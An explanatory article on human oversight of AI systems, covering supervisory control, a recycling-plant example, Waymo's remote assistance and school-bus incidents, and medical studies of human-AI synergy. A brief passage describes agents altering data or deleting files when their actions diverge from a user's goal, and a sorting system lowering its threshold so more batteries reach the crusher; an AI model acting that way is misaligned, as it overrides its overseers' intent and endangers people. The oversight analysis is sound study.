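# Human partners in AI oversight: when a person is needed to interpret what a system perceives and reasons about, and when this fails

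## What the human partner does

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person supplies information, judgement or approval before the automated output takes effect. For example, a radiologist checks a scan that software has marked as a possible brain haemorrhage, or a programmer decides whether coding software may delete a file. The human partner is the person who interprets what the system perceives or reasons about and can change what happens next. Here, a system's perception means its internal estimate of what its inputs show, and does not imply that it has experiences.

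Most of these systems are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. A language model is a neural network that computes which word or word fragment is likely to come next in a text, and it writes by repeating that step.

The usual reason for adding a person is to reduce risk, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to limit harm, so a person's presence alone does not qualify. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

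### From flight control to machine learning

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. In a closed loop, a controller measures the effect of its last action, compares it with the desired state and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. Mid-twentieth-century engineers analysed pilots and gunners the same way. A pilot watches the gap between the aircraft's actual and intended course and moves the stick to shrink it. Beals (1952), in *The human operator as a link in closed-loop control systems*, called for engineers and bioscientists to work more closely together as machines grew more complex. Fogel (1957), in *The Human Computer in Flight Control*, described a wider range of work for the pilot, from repetitive corrections up to reprogramming all the lower levels of decision.

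Computers gradually took over the repetitive corrections. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed remotely operated underwater vehicles, including semi-autonomous ones that a person supervised without steering every movement. Engineers called this supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, traced the term to an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report the results in summary. They applied it to aircraft, ships, power stations, chemical plants and industrial robots, and divided the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience to plan better. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming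 and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing.

Machine learning researchers adopted the phrase "human in the loop", often for people who label training examples and also for people who check a model's outputs. Supervising a neural network differs from supervising a conventional autopilot, whose control rules engineers design and can look up. Nobody writes the rules a neural network uses to label an image, so the person overseeing it has to infer much of what it is doing.

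### One decision, step by step

Imagine a recycling plant where a camera hangs over a conveyor belt and a neural network sorts the objects that pass under it. Drink cans go to a crusher. Lithium batteries must not, because a crushed battery can catch fire. One decision runs as follows:

1. A dented metal cylinder comes down the belt with a piece of cardboard over half of it. It is a battery.
2. The camera records an image, which contains the cylinder's colour and part of its outline but not its weight.
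3. The network computes an internal estimate: 55 per cent can, 43 per cent battery, 2 per cent something else.
4. No option reaches 90 per cent, so the software holds the object back and sends the picture to an operator with a question: can or battery?
5. The operator notices a terminal at one end and answers "battery".
6. A mechanical arm drops the object into a fireproof bin.

The operator in step five judges from the same picture as the network. If the cardboard had covered the terminal, she would have had little advantage over the network unless she could walk to the belt and pick the object up.

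The threshold in step four determines how much of the work reaches a person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a more exact rule, conformal prediction. The designers choose a probability, say 95 per cent, and the system produces a set of labels that contains the correct one with at least that probability. If the set holds a single label, the system acts on it; if it holds several, a person chooses among them. Restricting the person's choice to this set made the joint decision more accurate on certain tasks. However, the guarantee is an average over many objects, so the system can still act on a wrong label without anyone seeing it. The guarantee also depends on new objects resembling those on which the designers calibrated the rule.

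A language model goes through similar steps with text in place of the image. The user may receive a paragraph, a proposed command or a question, rather than a list of percentages showing the model's internal estimate. Developers have improved results by letting models use more computing power to generate intermediate steps before the final answer, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The human partner can also read this intermediate text, called the model's chain of thought.

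### Two jobs with one name

The operator who answered "battery" named an object that the system could not identify with confidence. She needed to know about batteries but not about neural networks.

Suppose that a week later a battery in a bright red wrapper comes along, and the network estimates a 98 per cent probability that it is a can. That is above the threshold, so she gets no question about it, but she happens to see the picture on her monitor labelled "can" and stops the belt. She recognises the battery easily, but working out what the network responded to is harder. She goes through its other recent mistakes, finds that most of them involve red cylinders, and suspects that the network has been treating the colour of a popular soft drink as the mark of a can. By interpreting the system in this way, she learns which of its other labels to distrust.

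"Human in the loop" covers both identifying things for a system and interpreting the system, and skill at one is weak evidence of skill at the other. When a system flags a doubtful case for help, the person only has to judge it, but a confident error isn't flagged, so the person has to find it as well. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish handover, where a person takes over from a system that has failed or reached the limit of its competence, from error detection, which they rank as more demanding. They rank synergy above both, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

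Programmers who work with an AI agent help it both when it asks and by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of half a million completed turns and half a million user interruptions in Claude Code, the company's software agent for programmers. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason (35 per cent) was to offer a choice between approaches; another 12 per cent of stops were requests for missing passwords or access. Users most often interrupted (32 per cent) to supply missing technical context or a correction. These percentages rely on a Claude model's classification of the reasons. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that its questions partly reflect its uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

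### How closely the person is involved

In some systems, a person must approve each decision before the system acts on it. In others, the system acts by itself while the person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. Or the person may set goals beforehand and review the results. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches, which correspond roughly to these three roles, although people often use "human-in-the-loop" for all of them.

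Such labels give little information about how much the person can affect the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical test. It treats the system as an oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program *T* that can pause, put a question to an outside source *f*, and continue with the answer. Here, the person is *f*. A question is a "real query" only if the program can branch at that point and more than one final output, not counting an emergency stop, is still possible afterwards.

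If a system makes no real queries, the arrangement is "trivial monitoring": the system computes the same result whatever the person thinks, and the person can only let it through or halt it. If the system makes exactly one real query and the answer is the output, the arrangement is "endpoint action". "Involved interaction" allows more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with route planning. In trivial monitoring, a program offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, it offers a choice between the fastest route and the most economical. In involved interaction, it may ask when the driver is travelling and with whom, and end by recommending the train. In the recycling plant, an operator who has only a stop button is a trivial monitor, however attentive she is.

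Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction. With the same person available, a program that can consult them repeatedly can solve more problems than one that hands over once at the end, and each exchange is another chance to catch a fault. However, repeated consultation makes the program's course harder to predict. Their formalism also does not cover how well the person answers, which matters a great deal in practice. A permission request in Claude Code can be a real query, since a refusal may change what the program does next. Yet users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that automatic checking would replace approval of each action as the default on most plans. The person's answer therefore seldom changed anything, though this does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably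 for safe, routine commands.

Many users had already moved from approving actions to monitoring them. In Anthropic's earlier data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. This suggests that experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention, but the rates do not show whether they caught the errors that mattered.

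A person who only sets goals leaves most decisions to the system. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it, and that the agent can alter data or delete files when its actions diverge from the goal. If the plant's manager told the sorting software to hold back fewer objects for inspection, the software could comply by lowering its threshold from 90 to 60 per cent, and more batteries would reach the crusher. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, so a capable system does not have to run at this level.

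### Oversight in training and oversight in use

People also exercise judgement before a system goes into service. During training, workers at the plant might label thousands of pictures, and the training procedure would adjust the network to match their labels. If they make the same labelling mistake often enough, it will affect every later decision of that kind. Once the system is in use, the operator's answer decides what happens to one object but doesn't change the network unless somebody collects such answers and retrains it. After a language model's initial training, people may also rate or correct its answers during further refinement, called post-training.

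Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer tracking a model's accuracy over many cases and eventually retraining it. Each kind can inform the other. The operator who noticed the problem with red wrappers could stop the belt herself, but only the people who maintain the network could remove the fault.

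In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and "oversight" for later review and for governance. By their definitions, the operator who answers before the arm moves is exercising control. But Sterz and colleagues call her work oversight, which is the broader and more common usage.

### What a useful partner needs

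To be useful, a person in any of these positions needs access to the relevant evidence, the competence to judge it, time to do so, and the authority to change the outcome. The following sections test these requirements against cases from driving, medicine, programming and other fields.

The list resembles one that Sterz and colleagues derive from the aim of reducing risk. They argue that a person can reliably avert a danger only if some available action would avert it (causal power) and the person can carry out that action (self-control), knows that the danger is imminent and which action would help (epistemic access), and wants to prevent it (fitting intentions). Knowing about the danger takes both evidence and the skill to interpret it, and a person can have one without the other. An operator who receives the word "can" without a picture lacks the evidence, while a new employee may have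 the picture but not know what a battery terminal looks like.

Interpreting a system takes more evidence and more knowledge than judging the subject it works on. The evidence also includes the system's estimates and its record of past errors. Manheim and Homewood add that an overseer generally needs to understand the system's inputs and outputs, its components and how they interact, and how it responds when conditions change. An excellent judge of batteries may have none of this evidence or knowledge.

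Some systems act too quickly for even a skilled person to oversee. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel-injector pumps, for which engineers have to build the limits in beforehand. Oversight can fail just as badly when too little happens. If monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, Sterz and colleagues count that as a failure of self-control, as they define it, even though the person has plenty of time to act.

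Authority is the easiest requirement to fake. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default, and Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include people only as a formality. Lack of authority may also affect how people see their own part in events. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had one. This finding is about how people felt, not how well they performed. Incentives can also discourage people from using the formal authority they have. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of a system's outputs. Similarly, an operator whose pay depends on the number of objects she clears has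 a reason to leave the belt running.

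## When a driverless car asks a person what it is seeing

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. When a taxi encounters something ambiguous on the road, its software can send a question to a person in a remote centre, who looks through the car's cameras and replies. Engineers call this remote assistance. It resembles the recycling plant's rule for unclear objects, except that the car may be standing in traffic while it waits.

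### Advice and remote driving

A remote assistant gives information or advice while the car's software steers and brakes, whereas a remote driver operates the controls. Delayed video or a lost connection could make a remote driver crash, but a car that only takes advice should be able to drive or stop safely without that advice.

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows its staff only to advise a truck. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck that gets no reply should still manoeuvre safely, for example by pulling off the freeway. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox described similar limits. Tesla, however, allows its staff, as a last resort, to take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

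Waymo says it has never used remote driving, although it has built one tool that comes close. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, agents had used this tool only in training.

### From question to answer

Waymo's agents respond to requests from the cars' software rather than watching the cars for problems. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software contacts an agent when more context might help with an ambiguous situation, even if the car could confidently proceed. Some requests are therefore precautions, and others have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. The system assigns each request to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of task.

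Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the feeds. The agent can therefore compare the street with the system's perception of it. If a lorry appears in the video but not in the picture, the agent learns both that the lorry is there and that the software has not detected it.

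In most exchanges, the car asks a question and an agent answers it. At a construction site with oddly placed cones, for example, Waymo says the car might ask which lane the cones are meant to close. In harder cases, the agent can propose a path or ask the car to use a particular lane. On one narrow, blocked street, an agent guided a car into a private driveway, which the software normally avoids, to let a truck through.

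Meanwhile the software keeps driving or holds the car still, and it continues to process sensor data. Waymo says the software usually resolves the question itself before the agent replies. The software can also reject or postpone the agent's advice. One of Waymo's videos shows a car delaying a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to enter its path.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way signal delay between car and agent of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", so the agent's reading and thinking probably take up most of that time.

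### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo also disclosed that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars, too few for each car to have a hidden driver. The newsletter Understanding AI, quoted in Human Progress' *Waymo reveals key stat 70 people oversee its 3000 vehicle fleet*, called the figure "an important clue" to how often the cars need help, and found it surprisingly small.

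However, the ratio alone is not enough to work out the number of requests, which also depends on how long each reply takes and how much of a shift agents spend replying. If agents are busy half the time and need 30 seconds per request, 70 of them would answer 4,200 requests an hour. If they are busy a tenth of the time and need two minutes, they would answer 210. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 an hour, so agents would answer one request every 6 miles in the first case and every 113 miles in the second. Both rates are consistent with the published staffing, and both exclude requests that the software resolves before anyone replies.

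Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need help, and in what share of requests human input changed the car's plan. All seven declined to give the frequency, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the cars are. Waymo called the data a trade secret. It also argued that the raw number of requests reveals little about performance, since its cars resolve most of them unaided, and said that the rate per mile had fallen materially. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6 per cent now. It did not publish the total number of interactions, so these shares show that one problem shrank relative to the others, but not how often its cars ask for help.

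Waymo has a point about the raw number of requests, since a car that asks too seldom can be more dangerous than one that asks too often. But the share of answers that changed the car's plan would be informative, especially alongside a count of how often the change improved it, which is the general test of whether a person adds accuracy.

### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus going the other way had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The road has no central divider, and Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

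The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) draws on video to describe what followed. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

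The board published this preliminary account on 3 March 2026. The board has established that the answer was wrong but not why the agent gave it. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the prompt, pressed the wrong button or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. Each cause would need a different remedy.

Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images. The first concern applies mainly to Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who hold local licences, but this agent was in Michigan. An ordinary delay of 150 milliseconds is also an unlikely explanation, because a bus takes far longer to load. The board has not ruled out an unusually bad connection.

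By early December 2026 the board had not announced a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the autonomous vehicle safety researcher Phil Koopman had estimated that the final report was 12 to 24 months away. The board has also widened its investigation to include a Waymo car passing a school bus on 25 March and cases of cars driving past lowered railway crossing arms, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

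### What has to go right when a car asks

For a request to help, the software has to register that it is uncertain. The Waymo in Austin did so, and had already stopped.

The car also has to ask a question whose answer settles what to do. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. "Are the red lights flashing or the stop arms out?" would be less ambiguous. Adding "I can't tell" as a third option would keep an unsure agent from having to guess.

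The agent also needs to see enough of the scene. A still image can catch a flashing light between flashes, which is one reason being able to rewind video helps. Other drivers' behaviour is weaker evidence. In Austin, four vehicles had illegally passed the bus before the agent replied.

The car must also be able to wait safely. The empty taxi at the school bus could have waited another minute with almost no consequence, but waiting caused problems in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though it sometimes asks a human agent to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the blackout. The surge of requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

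A company with enough remote agents for an average day may have too few when one event makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively, with less reliance on human confirmation. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

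A stopped car can also get in the way of emergency services. During a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to climb into a stopped Waymo and drive it to a nearby parking garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that it took him about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute to disengage the self-driving system, with Waymo's staff on the line.

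Finally, the software has to weigh the answer against its own evidence. Waymo has not published how it does this, but a calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose that the car's sensors put the probability of active signals at 60 per cent, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are active after the agent says "No" is

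(0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.98) ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent.

Whether 3 per cent is low enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If passing a loading school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the probability is below about 0.1 per cent. So it should wait, even though the agent is 98 per cent reliable and has said the way is clear. A second agent who also said "No" would bring the probability down to about 0.06 per cent, which is just low enough. This assumes that the two agents' mistakes are independent, which they might not be if both were looking at the same unclear video.

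The reverse error does much less harm. If the agent wrongly answers "Yes", the car loses a minute waiting for a bus that is not loading. A well-designed system could therefore act on a single "Yes" but require more evidence for a "No".

### Errors that raised no question

The school bus problem predates the Austin case. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 times that Waymos had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new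 incidents* (2026).

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that month. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company attributes the fault to a feature that keeps cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release had changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations but no collisions to the fault.

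This differs from what happened on East Oltorf Street. The recall report attributes the fault to the software's conclusion that the car should move and does not mention a request for help, though some cars may also have contacted an agent. Agents see a car only when it contacts them, and if the software was as confident in its mistake as the recycling network was about the red battery, it had no reason to ask for help.

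In October, Waymo's engineers instead found the fault while analysing a rise in the rate of school bus passings. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because the city's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles that pass them, whereas in Atlanta somebody had to see it happen.

Waymo finished installing the software update on 17 November 2025, yet Austin's school district reported five more school bus incidents that month. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had been an adequate remedy. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software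 Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, but in at least one of them, the January case in Austin, a person gave a wrong answer.

A driverless car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software again because a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

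In the most recent cases, too, the cars may have made errors without asking a person for help. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November 2026, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on purpose. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the state's complaint of "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Waymo said that the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Neither Waymo nor the state has said whether any of the cars asked for help, although Waymo had itself given closed lanes at a construction site as an example of when a car would. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, reports that Waymo then suspended freeway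 service nationwide and issued another recall, which also covers junctions where a person directs traffic by hand.

### The safety case and its critics

Waymo's main defence is its overall record. The company says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It also says that remote assistance plays no part in avoiding collisions, and that the software can refuse unsafe advice. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance programme, spent several days at one of its centres, and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. The audit covered training and procedures, which do not show how often agents answer correctly.

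All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. His office said the Austin car did not. In its letter, Waymo promises only that the software will refuse a path that is unsafe in real-time conditions. If no child or vehicle was in the way, driving past the bus could have passed that check and still been illegal. The NTSB has not said whether this is what happened. A car can check a person's answer only against the evidence it has, and it usually asks because that evidence is inconclusive. It can recognise a cyclist in a proposed path much more easily than it can recognise a wrong answer about a signal it was already unsure of.

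Koopman disputes the use of the overall record. By his rough estimate, Waymo's cars committed school bus violations at perhaps ten times the rate of human drivers. Waymo had said that after the November update its cars did better than people in such situations. Both his estimate and Waymo's crash figures could be right, since a car can be very good at avoiding serious crashes and still often pass school buses illegally. One reader of Koopman's article objected that saving lives overall may justify some worse behaviour in rare situations. But Waymo did not have to choose between the two, because it could have kept its cars away from school buses at pick-up and drop-off times, or put safety drivers in the cars, and still run the rest of its service.

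Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the Austin school district asked for the first of these and Waymo refused. The district had video of the violations and staff who knew what a school bus with its stop arms out looks like, but it had no authority over the cars. The remote agents could influence a car, but only after it had sent them a question. California's regulator had both the evidence and the authority when it closed the freeways to Waymo.

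## When adding a person improves the decision

Waymo has not published how often its agents' answers improve a car's plan, but researchers have collected the equivalent figures in several medical experiments. For each case, they recorded the doctor's own diagnosis, the system's diagnosis and the doctor's final decision, and compared all three with the correct answer. They could then count the mistakes the doctor prevented and introduced.

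*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses such counts to work out when a person and a system achieve synergy.

### Eight possible outcomes

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a particular injury. The person answers without help, the system gives its own answer, and then somebody, usually the same person, makes the final decision. Each of these three answers can be right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight combinations that Campagner and colleagues call reliance patterns. The last two columns show how often each pattern occurred in two of the studies they analysed.

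| Pattern | Person alone | System | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
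| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

Pattern 101 is a good override, as when the recycling plant's operator saw a red battery labelled "can" and stopped the belt. Pattern 010 is a harmful override, in which the person keeps a wrong answer although the system has the right one. In 011, the person benefits from deferring to the system. In 100, the person gives up a right answer for a wrong one, which is how automation bias appears in these counts. Patterns 001 and 110 are rarer because the final decision contradicts an answer that the person and the system shared.

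The team's accuracy is the combined probability of the four patterns that end in 1. The system's accuracy is the combined probability of the four with 1 in the middle. Patterns 011 and 111 belong to both groups, so they cancel when we subtract one total from the other:

Gain over the system alone = P(101) + P(001) − P(010) − P(110)

The same subtraction for the person gives:

Gain over the person alone = P(011) + P(001) − P(100) − P(110)

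Synergy means that both gains are above zero.

### The conditions for synergy

If the team never overrules an agreement between the person and the system, patterns 001 and 110 never occur, and the gain over the system reduces to P(101) − P(010). This is positive exactly when good overrides outnumber harmful ones. Campagner and colleagues call this condition human correction, meaning that when the final decision follows the person against the system, the system is more often wrong than right. The gain over the person reduces to P(011) − P(100), which is positive exactly when there is algorithmic correction, meaning that when the final decision follows the system against the person, the person is more often wrong than right. Under this assumption, the team therefore achieves synergy, beating both the person and the system, if and only if both conditions hold.

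In practice, it is enough to check for human correction when the system is more accurate than the person, because any team that beats the system also beats the person. When the person is more accurate, it is enough to check for algorithmic correction.

Teams sometimes abandon an answer that the person and the system share, for instance when a doctor takes a second look and notices something new. If these changes are right more often than wrong, they add to the team's gains over both the person and the system. Otherwise they reduce both gains by the same amount, and the two kinds of correction have to be large enough to make up for the loss. In a study of spinal X-rays, orthopaedists wrongly abandoned a shared answer 16 times and rightly abandoned one 10 times, a net loss of six decisions out of 288. Their other corrections more than made up for this, and the team was right in 88 per cent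 of cases, compared with 79 per cent for the orthopaedists alone and 78 per cent for the system alone. However, the study used only 12 images, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

### Two worked examples

In the knee MRI study, radiologists classified lesions on their own, then saw a system's answer and could change their minds. Human correction failed because they made 238 harmful overrides and only 202 good ones. With one other gain and 11 other losses, the team made 46 fewer correct decisions than the system out of 1,548, giving it an accuracy of 0.77 against the system's 0.80.

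The advice still helped the radiologists. They made 46 + 1 − 21 − 11 = 15 more correct decisions than they did alone, which raised their accuracy from 0.76 to 0.77. A hospital that compared assisted radiologists only with unassisted ones would conclude that the partnership worked, and would not learn that the system was more accurate on its own.

The colorectal counts come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-one endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, watched 504 short videos of lesions and judged whether each lesion was an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. They made 954 good overrides and 251 harmful ones. Out of 10,580 decisions, the team got 775 more right than the system alone (954 + 245 − 251 − 173) and 359 more than the endoscopists alone (827 + 245 −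 540 − 173). The team's accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the endoscopists and 0.73 for the system. The system's help raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 61 per cent for less experienced doctors and 15 per cent for experts.

The system's score of 73 per cent is open to dispute because it counts every lesion as an error if the endoscopist found the system's output uncertain or did not notice it. The output changed from frame to frame, and sometimes the system made no prediction. When an automatic procedure read the same output, with uncertain results still counted as errors, the system scored 79.3 per cent, only about one point below the team. Without the lesions for which the endoscopists found the output uncertain, the system scores 84.9 per cent, but the remaining lesions are probably easier. The fairest figure depends on what a clinic without an endoscopist's judgement would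 do about an undecided lesion.

The option of answering "uncertain" also means the person and the system could both be wrong without agreeing, so not all 245 cases of pattern 001 are overruled agreements. The endoscopists' unaided session always came first, at least two weeks before the assisted one, so some of their changed answers may reflect practice or ordinary inconsistency. A group that judged the videos twice without advice would have shown how many, but the experiment had none.

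### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven studies in all. In five of them the advice came from a simulated system instead of a working one.

| Study | System | Person alone | System alone | Team | Good overrides | Harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 |
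| Bleeding in the bowel | simulated | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | simulated | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | simulated | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | real | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 |

The three teams that achieved synergy were the ones whose doctors were more accurate than the system, though only slightly for the X-rays. In the other four studies the system was more accurate, human correction failed, and the team's accuracy fell between the person's and the system's. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". Their explanation is that a strong system can discourage people from correcting it, so the team gets cases wrong that the person had right.

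The counts fit at least as well with the explanation that these doctors were still correcting the system, but lost accuracy mainly by overruling it when it was right. In the knee study, the radiologists were right and the system wrong 223 times, and they gave way in only 21 of those cases. When the system was right and they were wrong, they kept their own answer in 238 of 284 cases. The other three unsuccessful teams gave way more often, but still kept between 59 and 66 per cent of their wrong answers against correct advice, and about 85 per cent of their right answers against bad advice.

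A better system also makes it harder to override well, even if the person behaves as before. Suppose the system is right in nine out of ten disagreements. For good overrides to outnumber harmful ones, the person must be more than nine times as likely to keep their own answer when it is right as when it is wrong. For the knee radiologists, this ratio had to be only about 1.3, because the system was right in 284 disagreements and they were right in 223. They kept 91 per cent of their right answers and 84 per cent of their wrong ones, a ratio of 1.1, which was too low. The endoscopists in the colorectal study needed a ratio of less than 1, and they kept 64 per cent of their right answers and 23 per cent of their wrong ones, a ratio of 2.7.

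All four unsuccessful teams worked with simulated systems, while two of the three successful ones worked with real systems. With only seven studies, we cannot separate the effect of simulation from that of the system's relative accuracy. Doctors may find a simulated system's errors harder to spot if its advice lacks the signs of uncertainty that a real system might give.

Whether doctors answer before or after seeing the AI's advice may also matter. In all seven studies they gave their own answer first, which Campagner and colleagues recommend as one way to keep people's judgement active. Yet *Rams, hounds and white boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), the original report on the knee and heart studies, found that doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate than those who answered first, and more accurate than either the humans or the AI alone. So two of the four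 failures may be partly due to the procedure. *Process over Skill* (Cabitza, 2026), a later study of nine ways of coordinating diagnoses, likewise concludes that a well-structured process can matter more than the individual partners' skill.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Seven medical studies, several of them by the same researchers, are a narrow base of evidence. The best-known meta-analysis on this question, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 effect sizes. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI system alone and the two together.

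The researchers used Hedges' *g* to compare tasks with different scoring. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. It also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If unaided people average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.5 means that people with the system's help average about 75.

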